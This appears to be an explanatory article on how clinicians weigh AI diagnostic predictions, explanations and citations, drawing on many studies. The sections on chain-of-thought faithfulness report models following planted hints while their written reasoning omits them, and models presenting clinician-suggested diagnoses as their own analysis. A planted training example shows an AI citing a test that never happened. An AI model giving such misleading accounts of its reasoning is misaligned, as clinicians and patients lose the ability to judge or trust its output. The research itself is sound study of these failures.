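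A language model can do the arithmetic correctly but start from the wrong base rate. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave GPT-4 the questions from the US survey, 100 times each. Its median answer to the abstract question was correct, and its estimate after a positive mammogram was 8%, far better than the clinicians' 50%. But one question presented a man with bacteria in his urine and no urinary symptoms as a possible case of urinary tract infection. GPT-4 put the probability of infection after a positive culture at 90%, when the evidence supports 8% at most, probably because it accepted the diagnosis the question suggested. GPT-4's error rate is out of date, but a clinician can still mislead a newer model by describing a patient in terms of the suspected disease.

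### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update a probability. It is simplest when written with odds:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

In the first example, the odds before the alert are 20 to 980, or 1/49. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 10%, which is 9. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9/49 after the alert, which is the same 16% probability as in the table.

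A model's flag adds no new evidence if it is based on a finding the clinician has already counted. Suppose 10% of a group of patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1/9. A radiologist sees a shadow on a patient's X-ray, with a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the odds to 5/9, or a probability of 36%. A model then flags the same X-ray, also with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the model responded to the same shadow, the probability is still 36%. Multiplying by the second likelihood ratio would count the shadow twice, giving odds of 25/9, or a probability of 74%.

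Counting patients shows where the difference comes from. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have pneumonia. The shadow appears in 50 of them and in 90 of the 900 others, so 50 of the 140 patients with a shadow have pneumonia (36%). The model's flag can then do several things within that group of 140:

| How the model relates to the shadow | Flagged, with pneumonia | Flagged, without pneumonia | Probability of pneumonia |
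|---|---|---|---|
| Uses independent evidence | 25 | 9 | 74% |
| Partly uses the shadow | 35 | 36 | 49% |
| Flags every shadow | 50 | 90 | 36% |

The likelihood ratio that the radiologist needs is therefore the one among patients who have the shadow:

share flagged among those with pneumonia and a shadow ÷ share flagged among those with a shadow but no pneumonia

In the middle row, this is 70% divided by 40%, or 1.75, although the model's likelihood ratio among all patients could still be 5.

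The radiologist and the model can agree often even if their evidence is independent, because both detect the disease. Their evidence overlaps in the relevant sense if they also tend to agree among patients who all have the disease, or among patients who all don't. For example, a harmless scar might mislead both.

People often miss this kind of overlap. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many people treated related pieces of information as if each were new, and so shifted their beliefs too much. The doctor who hears the daughter's remark from the daughter, the ambulance crew and the triage nurse can make the same mistake.

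The breathless woman's doctor could also count the same evidence twice when using CoDE-HF. Suppose her age, swollen ankles and heart disease have already made the doctor suspect heart failure. The score uses all of these, so the doctor should not treat her score of 62 as independent confirmation. It is better to start from the score and add only what it leaves out. A score of 62% corresponds to odds of about 1.6. If, among patients with similar scores, breathlessness on lying flat is twice as common in those with heart failure as in those without it, the odds double and the probability rises to about 77%. The comparison has to be among patients with similar scores to avoid counting the score's information again. Alur and colleagues' test for side information uses patients whom a model cannot distinguish for the same reason.

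### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how clinicians combine a model's probability with their own. In it, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The study used a two-by-two design in which radiologists worked with or without a model's predictions, and with or without the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results).

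The model, CheXpert, was an image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gave a probability for each finding and had no access to the patient's history. Before starting, the radiologists learned how accurate it was and what information it used, and saw its output for 50 example patients. They then moved a slider to show how likely they thought each finding was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

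Radiologists are expensive to recruit and vary in skill, so the researchers compared each one's work under different conditions. In one version, 159 radiologists read a different set of 15 cases in each of the four conditions. In another, 33 read the same 60 cases in all four, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier readings. The other 35 read 50 cases without the model and then read them again with it.

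CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an area under the curve of 0.85. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's own readings would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists had something to add. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* found the same with other data, where five X-ray models and radiologists' written reports each contained information that the other lacked.

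Seeing the model's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. They moved their probabilities closer to the model's, narrowing the gap by about 18%, but their distance from the correct answer, which averaged 22.6 percentage points with the X-ray alone, hardly changed. They also took about 4% longer.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. When the model gave a very low probability to a finding, seeing the prediction made the radiologists more accurate. When the probability was in the middle of the range, seeing it made them less accurate. The predictions also made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure, and less accurate when they had been confident that a finding was absent. Ordinary variation between readings may explain some of this last difference, since a second reading of an X-ray tends to be less extreme than a very confident first one.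 It can't explain why the effect varied with the model's probability, because the model's prediction for each X-ray was fixed.

Clinical history did help on average, reducing the distance from the correct answer by 4%, or about 0.9 percentage points. The strength of this evidence depends on how the correct answer was defined. Most findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used expert opinion. Five experienced chest specialists at another hospital gave a probability for each finding, and the researchers counted the finding as present if the average was above 50%.

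These specialists had read the clinical history, so a radiologist who had also read it might agree with them partly for that reason. The appendix supports this concern. The benefit of history grew to 1.4 points when the researchers replaced the specialists' verdict with the average of other participants who had seen the history, and it disappeared when they used participants who had seen only the X-ray. Doctors have good reason to think a patient's history is informative, but the experiment cannot measure precisely how much it improves diagnosis.

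The choice of standard also affects how the model compares with the radiologists. Judged against the participants who had seen the history, CheXpert was more accurate than 43% of radiologists, instead of 78%. Its predictions did not help on average under any of the alternative standards except one. That standard used the specialists' average probability without converting it to a yes or no, and under it there was a small gain of 0.6 points.

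### Two errors in using the prediction

To find out why the radiologists gained so little, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the way they changed their estimates:

log(final odds) = b · log(likelihood ratio of the model's prediction) + d · log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

This is Bayes' rule if b and d are both 1 and the likelihood ratio accounts for what the radiologist already knows. Radiologists can depart from it in two ways.

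Automation neglect means giving the model's output less weight than it deserves, so b is smaller than d in the equation. Researchers have also found the reverse, automation bias, in trials that planted errors in a model's output. Signal dependence neglect means treating the model's output and one's own judgement as separate evidence when both rest partly on the same information. In the equation, the radiologist uses the likelihood ratio for all patients instead of the correct one, which is for patients whose X-rays look the same to that radiologist.

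The researchers could not observe what a radiologist saw in an image, so they used the probabilities the radiologist had given without the model as a stand-in. They then trained boosted trees to estimate the chance of each finding from those probabilities and the model's prediction together. This gave them a benchmark for correct updating, provided that the radiologists' stated probabilities captured the information they had in common with the model.

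The equation fitted the data much better with signal dependence neglect than without it. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists showed both errors. A weight of 0.26 turns a likelihood ratio of 5 into 5^0.26, or about 1.5.

If d is 1, automation neglect alone wastes information but does not make decisions worse. Suppose a radiologist who would treat at 50% puts the chance of pneumonia at 36%, and the model's independent evidence should raise it to 74%. A radiologist who gives this evidence too little weight might reach only 46% and not treat, the same decision they would have made without the model, or might reach 55% and correctly treat. Their estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the model changes their decision, it changes it to the one that full use of the evidence would support. The estimate of 0.88 for d is close enough to 1 to make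 this a reasonable approximation, though in theory any departure from 1 can make some decisions worse.

Signal dependence neglect can worsen decisions by pushing an estimate too far or in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees something suspicious on an X-ray and puts the probability at 50%, and the model then gives 30%. On its own, 30% is evidence for the finding, since it is twice the base rate, and the likelihood ratio is about 2.4. But the model may usually give a much higher probability when an X-ray looks this suspicious and the finding is present. In that case 30% is evidence against the finding, and the radiologist should lower the estimate. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the model's information and their own would instead raise it, to 71% if they give the model's evidence full weight or to 56% if they give it a weight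 of 0.26.

This is what happened in the experiment. When the model's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by how the model's apparent evidence, considered alone, compared with its true evidence once they allowed for the radiologist's own reading:

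| True evidence compared with apparent evidence | Share of readings | Change in distance from the experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at least as strong | 25% | 9.5 points closer |
| Same direction, but weaker | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
| Opposite direction | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

These changes almost cancel out when weighted by each group's share, which matches the lack of an average gain. The fitted equation predicts the right directions but much smaller changes than observed in the first two groups, so it does not fully describe what the radiologists did.

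The two errors can partly offset each other. In the earlier example with the shadow, a radiologist at 36% who gives the model's flag a weight of 0.26 ends up at about 46%. If the model used the same shadow, the right answer is 36%, and the low weight has kept the radiologist from jumping to 74%. If the model used independent evidence, the right answer is 74%, and the radiologist has discounted most of that evidence. Telling radiologists to trust the model more would therefore help with some X-rays and cause more double-counting with others.

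Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, generalizes this argument. When people ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own, too little trust in the AI can protect them, and a more capable AI can make them less accurate because they double-count stronger evidence. In data from ChatBench, where people answered questions with the help of a language model, they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, yet their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. Double-counting therefore does not always cancel the benefit of an AI, particularly when the AI has a lot of information that the user lacks.

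### Leaving the case to the radiologist or the model

If radiologists are bad at combining a model's prediction with their own judgment, a hospital might do better to rely on one or the other for each case. Agarwal and colleagues used the model's prediction for each case to calculate whether the model alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the prediction should decide it. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed finding.

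For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best policy left almost every case to the model if a missed finding cost less than $100. If the cost was very high, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the model's prediction. When the model was confident that a finding was absent, it was more accurate alone than a radiologist who had seen its prediction. When the model was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate if they did not see its prediction.

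If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would leave only 21% of cases to the model, even with a missed finding costing $10,000, and radiologists would use its predictions in the rest. So the case for having radiologists and the model work separately depends on the errors radiologists made in the experiment, which training or a better way of presenting the predictions might reduce. The radiologists had seen only 50 examples of the model's output, and nobody told them afterwards which of their answers were right.

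Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzes data from the same 227 radiologists but for 15 findings, with each probability converted to a yes or no. Accuracy was 90.09% without the model and 90.61% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the model. This correlation was weaker and statistically uncertain in some subgroups, and it does not show that teaching calibration would help. The experts considered only about one finding in twenty present, so a reader who marked every finding absent would have scored higher than either accuracy figure.

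Separating the radiologist from the model also creates practical problems. The calculation covers one finding at a time, but an X-ray can show several. If the model is confident about the heart and uncertain about the lungs, a radiologist still has to open the image, and the hospital saves little time. A radiologist who knows how the hospital assigns cases could infer that the model was uncertain about every X-ray that arrives without a prediction, and might read it differently.

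Radiologists respond to a model differently as they gain experience with it, though not necessarily better. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a US hospital system that introduced a model for detecting pulmonary embolism on CT scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms the model flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned when the model was right, or they may have stopped questioning it. The study could not distinguish between these explanations because it had no independent diagnosis for each scan.

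## Explanations and citations that resemble clinical reasoning

When a junior doctor proposes a diagnosis, a senior colleague usually asks why. Bihorac (2026) gives an example from ward rounds in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. If a resident suggests amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerves that control movement, Bihorac can ask which finding prompted the idea and how the resident explains the patient's drooping eyelids, which ALS rarely causes. A resident who examined the patient and knows the disease can usually answer, while one who guessed will struggle. Between colleagues, a good explanation is therefore evidence of sound reasoning, even though doctors sometimes reconstruct their reasons afterwards.

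How strongly a convincing reason supports a diagnosis depends on how hard it is to produce one for a wrong diagnosis. Suppose residents give convincing reasons for 90% of their correct diagnoses and 30% of their wrong ones (all figures here are invented). The likelihood ratio is 3, so a convincing reason triples the odds that the resident is right. But a language model can write fluent medical prose about almost any diagnosis. If its reasons are convincing for 95% of its correct diagnoses and 90% of its wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a convincing reason barely changes the odds that the model is right.

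Clinicians want models to explain their predictions. In the survey *Expectations of Intensive Care Physicians Regarding an AI-Based Decision Support System*, 163 of 171 physicians (95%) thought it important to understand the criteria behind a prediction. One doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink".

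### Heatmaps and feature weights

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. Feature weights divide a risk score's output among its inputs. One common method, SHAP, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose a score gives a patient a 20% risk without their age or blood test result, 30% with age alone, 50% with the blood test alone and 70% with both. Age adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its contribution is 15. The blood test adds 30 or 40, so its contribution is 35.

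*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the methods that produce these numbers show which features influenced a prediction, but not what associations the model has learned. In the pneumonia project, a weight for asthma would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but not that intensive care was the cause. A heatmap that highlights one side of the chest could mean that the classifier detected either a collapsed lung or the tube that treats it.

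Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether seeing the image areas a model had used would keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the US written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without a model, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half, chosen at random, also saw the image areas.

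Without a model, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with each type of help:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and image areas |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Showing clinicians the image areas recovered only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy they lost with the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2). Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left them less accurate than they were without the model.

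Other experiments also suggest that most of the benefit comes from the prediction itself. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants received a model's advice with either its general performance figures, the contribution of each feature or an explanation by example. All three groups detected about 60% of infections, so explaining the individual prediction worked no better than reporting the model's overall performance.

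Clinicians may also excuse an explanation that is obviously wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in children's healthcare in which many participants failed to notice that explanations contradicted one another. When an explanation conflicted with known medical facts, some concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

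### Why written reasoning may invite too much trust

Lack and colleagues argue that a chain of thought makes this kind of deference easier. It often reads like a person deliberating, with phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", so users may credit the model with understanding and see it as able to take over a judgement.

Lack and colleagues think people defer to a model when they have that impression and also believe the model is the better judge. The impression alone is not enough, since people would not let just anyone calculate a drug dose. Machines' reputation for precision and claims that AI outperforms doctors both encourage the belief that the model is the better judge. A clinician may then let the model's reasons replace their own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. Users may also not see the full chain of thought, since many products show only a summary written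 by a smaller model or a label such as "analysing".

Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be discouraged from asking models for reasons to show users. Citing the philosopher Alex John London, they prefer the kind of evidence doctors have for drugs. Doctors can prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works, because trials show it helps a particular group of patients. In the same way, clinicians need to know whether a model improves care and in which cases it tends to be wrong.

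The comparison with drugs is a good guide to whether a hospital should adopt a model, but it is less useful to a clinician judging one answer about one patient. A trial might show that 10% of a model's answers are wrong without showing whether a particular answer is one of them. A reason displayed with the answer could help the clinician judge it if the reason reflected what produced the answer, or if reading it helped clinicians notice mistakes. Lack and colleagues make a theoretical argument and did not test either possibility, but other researchers have.

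### What the written reasoning leaves out

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as information passing through the written steps:

prompt → chain of thought → answer

A chain of thought is unfaithful when some of the information bypasses the written steps and goes directly from the prompt to the answer. A faithful one doesn't have to list every calculation, but according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it has to identify the factors that mattered and correctly describe how they led to the answer.

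A model's written reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer, even in simple arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe research on the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near these two. But when researchers asked how it had found the answer, its explanation was the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying.

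Researchers more often test faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a question with and without a statement such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers who warn that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

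Afolabi and colleagues used this method with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The table shows what happened when the hint pointed to a wrong answer:

| Model | Chose the hinted answer | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

Wrong hints reduced the models' accuracy by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint much more often than the other models but followed it about as often as they did, so a more open explanation did not mean a more reliable answer. Developers train models to follow instructions, which may explain why stating the answer outright has such a strong effect. A clinician who mentions a suspected diagnosis gives a milder hint.

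Afolabi and colleagues also gave the models example questions in which the correct answer was always option B. Similar patterns had misled older models, but this one had little effect.

Afolabi and colleagues then tested the reasons by deleting each finding that an explanation cited and asking the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer, which they interpret as a sign that many of the cited findings had not influenced it. This is weaker evidence than the results with hints, because exam questions usually contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis, and a good doctor would often keep the diagnosis without one of them.

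They also report that deletions helped more often than they harmed, but they are comparing the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. Each model had answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly, so the first share is based on very few cases. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points.

The explanation that a clinician reads may omit more than the chain of thought does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 12 models that generate a separate chain of thought before the answer shown to users. Words related to a hint the models were given appeared in 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. These figures come from a keyword search, which cannot distinguish admitting to the use of a hint from just mentioning it, but the gap is large.

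A correct answer does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. In a test with 150 medical exam questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of incorrect ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research showing that faithfulness also varies with the model and the task. One comparison found that models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without this training.

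These tests show that written reasoning can leave out something that decided the model's answer, but they don't show how often this happens when clinicians use current models with real patients. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study comparing a model's internal workings with its written reasoning. Yet researchers often assume that the two match. Of the 35 recent medical AI papers Barez and colleagues examined, 14 relied on chain of thought as an explanation in a way that mattered to their main claims.

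### An argument can help without being a record

Barez and colleagues share many of Lack and colleagues' doubts but recommend still using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, as long as nobody treats them as a sufficient explanation. Some experimental evidence supports showing clinicians written reasons.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. The radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the group without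 help and 7.2 points higher than that of the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Part of that advantage may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it explained its answer step by step and in 75% when it gave the standard answer, a difference of one case in 20. The 7.2-point advantage was no longer statistically significant after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

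Still, the result is evidence against a general ban on showing an AI's reasons. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where some of the researchers work, says that the steps can make an AI's assumptions visible, while short answers and bare lists can encourage misplaced confidence. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade report on the study, adds that the lists of possible diagnoses increased the risk of following incorrect suggestions, although doctors use similar lists themselves.

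The step-by-step explanations may have helped radiologists without showing how GPT-4 reached its answers. In Spitzer and colleagues' published example, the text starts with the diagnosis, a cancer that has spread from the eye, and then lists the evidence. A language model generates text in order, so the steps after the diagnosis cannot have produced it. They can still give a radiologist useful claims to check against the scans and the patient's history.

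### Citations that appear to support an answer

Some medical language models search a library before answering and cite the passages they find. A citation shows that the software retrieved a passage and that the model listed it as a source, but someone still has to judge whether the passage supports the answer.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians make that judgement. Their system, CORA, searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook, up to three times if the first results seemed insufficient. It then passed the ten most relevant passages to a language model, which chose an answer and listed the passages it had used.

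Forty-six physicians who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer before keeping or changing their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

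An average like this combines two skills: accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Chanda and colleagues measured them separately. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the physician was wrong and the model right, and is the share in which the physician switched to the model's answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the physician was right and the model wrong, and is the share in which the physician kept their own answer:

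RAIR = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

RSR = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

Ideally, both would be 100%. A physician who always followed the model would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and one who always ignored it would have the reverse. The RSR covers 17 of the 23 lost answers. The published counts imply that in the other six, physicians abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given.

Both measures changed sharply with the physicians' ratings of the citations:

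| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians accepted correct advice more than twice as often, but their resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92% to 34.8%. The resistance figures come from only 25 and 23 decisions, with 95% confidence intervals of 79% to 100% and 17% to 53%, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

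The citations may not have caused all of this difference. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. To separate these effects, researchers would have to assign supportive, irrelevant and contradictory passages to right and wrong answers at random. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it cannot show how much of the overall improvement came from the answers, the citations or a second look at the question.

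### Why trusting the citations was still reasonable

CORA was more likely to be right when its citations seemed supportive. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. CORA correctly answered 92.9% of the questions for which at least two physicians found a supportive citation, and 65.8% of the rest. However, these percentages imply that CORA got 24 questions wrong, and that at least two physicians had found a supportive citation for 11 of them.

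The physicians also had good reason to defer to CORA. Among disagreements in which one side was right, there were 144 where a citation seemed supportive. CORA was right in 121 of them, and the physicians' final answers were right in 101. In the 75 where no citation seemed supportive, CORA was right in 50 and the physicians' final answers in 40. The physicians would therefore have done better by always following CORA. They trusted the citations too much when CORA was wrong and too little when it was right.

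Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians may mistake a passage on the right topic for one that establishes the answer. Suppose a model recommends the antibiotic doxycycline for a pregnant woman with rosacea and cites a passage about the drug's effectiveness for rosacea. The passage covers the right disease and drug, but it doesn't address pregnancy, when doctors generally avoid doxycycline.

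The experiment made the citations easier to check than they often are in practice. The passages were on the screen with relevant sentences highlighted, and the physicians had to rate each passage. In research cited by Lack and colleagues, fewer than 1% of people who saw Google's AI summaries clicked through to a source. But the researchers also withheld some useful information from the physicians. They hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook and told the physicians not to consult anything else.

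Searching for sources improved the answers of weaker models more than those of stronger ones. On exam questions for which the search found enough material, it raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small model, from 76.9% to 85.5%, and that of GPT-5 from 92.7% to 93.0%. GPT-5 gained more on recently published cases, from 77.1% to 80.5%. When a strong model answers familiar questions, citations are therefore useful mainly because clinicians can check them.

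### What clinicians noticed in AICare

Seeing an AI system's reasons can help clinicians find mistakes, including their own. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, studied 16 kidney and obstetrics clinicians in China who used AICare. The system shows how a patient's predicted risk has changed over time and which measurements contributed most to it, and provides a recommendation written by a language model.

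One senior doctor noticed that the language model had flagged a digestive disease although its recorded value was zero, an error the doctor could identify because both the claim and the data were available. Another doctor, who usually focused on albumin and potassium, saw that AICare gave weight to sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said this "opened up my thinking" and would prompt her to check the literature, since her habits could be "fixed and limited".

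The clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale when they used AICare, but the study did not show that they became more accurate. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight of them, who were right in 62.5% of cases without AICare and 72.5% with it. That difference could easily be due to chance. If confidence rises more than accuracy, clinicians may become less likely to look for errors.

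The benefit may also depend on the clinician's seniority. In screen recordings, nine senior clinicians inspected individual points on the risk curve more than three times as often as three junior ones, and compared past and current data about four times as often. This matters because clinicians can use a displayed reason to catch a mistake only if they examine it. The junior clinicians' accuracy fell from 73% alone to 60% with AICare, while that of five senior clinicians rose from 56% to 80%. These groups are far too small to establish a difference.

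### Reasons that can be checked and reasons that can only seem plausible

If an AI's explanation makes a specific claim about a symptom, a test result or an image, clinicians can check it against the patient. Bihorac describes a training exercise in which researchers planted an error in an AI's advice. The patient had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS and cited an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, that the physicians had never received. They could have exposed the invented evidence by looking for the test in the patient's records, without knowing how the model worked.

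A claim about a source is just as easy to check if the clinician can open the passage. The passage has to support the specific recommendation for this kind of patient. Claims about what happened inside the model are different, because a clinician usually has nothing to compare them with:

| Displayed reason | What a clinician can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A test result in the written reasoning | Whether the patient had the test and what it showed | Whether the result influenced the answer |
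| A cited guideline | Whether the passage supports this treatment for this patient | Whether the model would have given the same answer without it |
| A highlighted area of an X-ray | Whether there is an abnormality in that area | Which feature of the area the model used |
| A statement that the model considered and rejected another diagnosis | Whether the patient's findings rule that diagnosis out | Whether the comparison affected the answer |

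An explanation may leave out the most important finding even if every statement in it is true. An argument for ALS could include the woman's weakness and trouble swallowing but not the antibodies. Checking only the stated reasons would not reveal the omission, so the clinician also has to go through the patient's findings and look for any that the diagnosis doesn't explain.

When a clinician cannot check a reason, its plausibility mostly reflects how well it fits what the clinician already believes, so it may not match whether the reason is correct. Some AICare users distrusted the weight it gave to uric acid or to cystatin C, a marker of kidney function. They may have found a fault in the model or rejected a useful cue. The doctor who planned to read about sodium could find out whether it predicts poor outcomes in kidney patients, but not whether AICare gave it weight for that reason.

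## What agreement and disagreement with a model show

When a doctor and a colleague examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis, both have reason to be more confident. They could have made the same mistake, but there are usually many possible wrong diagnoses, so two doctors who were both wrong would probably disagree. Clinicians may feel equally reassured when a language model agrees with them. Whether that is justified depends largely on whether the model's input included their diagnosis.

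Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 700 of 1,000 patients. A model correctly diagnoses 80%, regardless of whether the doctor is right, and when both are wrong they choose the same wrong diagnosis half the time (all figures are invented). The table compares this model with two that see the doctor's diagnosis first and adopt it in half or all of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed:

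| | Patients on whom they agree | Doctor right when they agree | Patients on whom they disagree | Doctor right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model works alone | 590 | 95% | 410 | 34% |
| Model copies half the time | 795 | 79% | 205 | 34% |
| Model always copies | 1,000 | 70% | 0 | – |

Agreement from the model that works alone raises the probability that the doctor is right from 70% to 95%. Agreement from the model that always copies adds nothing, and a doctor who counts it as new evidence is committing an extreme form of signal dependence neglect. Copying makes disagreement rarer but, in this example, no less informative. When the model that copies half the time disagrees, the doctor is still right in only 34% of cases. Real cases that are hard for doctors may also be hard for models, so even independent agreement may be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

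When a model and a physician agree, it isn't always clear whether they reached the same decision independently. In *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025), an AI system's recommendations matched the physicians' decisions in 56.8% of 461 remote visits. The system offered physicians suggestions for prescriptions and tests, but it is unknown whether the physicians looked at these suggestions before deciding. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from physicians following the AI.

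### How a clinician's opinion gets into the model's answer

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured copying in the other direction, from the clinician to the model. They removed the doctors' reasoning from 61 *New England Journal of Medicine* case records and gave the cases to 21 variants of eight language models. The variants differed mainly in how much reasoning they generated before answering. Each variant worked through each case 20 times with no added input, 20 times with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and 20 times with a flawed list. The researchers instructed the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

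When the models had only the case, 65.8% of their runs shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's list, compared with 93.5% after they had seen the list. The share of runs with at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

Lopez and colleagues use the term "content steering" for cases where a model adopts diagnoses or plans the clinician has mentioned and presents them as its own analysis. They measure how much more the model's answers overlap with the clinician's than when the model works alone, because two careful readers of the same case will often think of the same diseases.

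The expert's list increased the share of the models' answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and all 21 variants improved. But the list always contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying from the list. The experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

To create the flawed list, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The list contained no argument against the correct diagnosis, but the models still included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. One variant of Gemini 3 Pro was essentially unaffected, while GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the comparison, included the correct diagnosis 29.8 points less often. The drop was statistically significant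 in 14 of the 21 variants.

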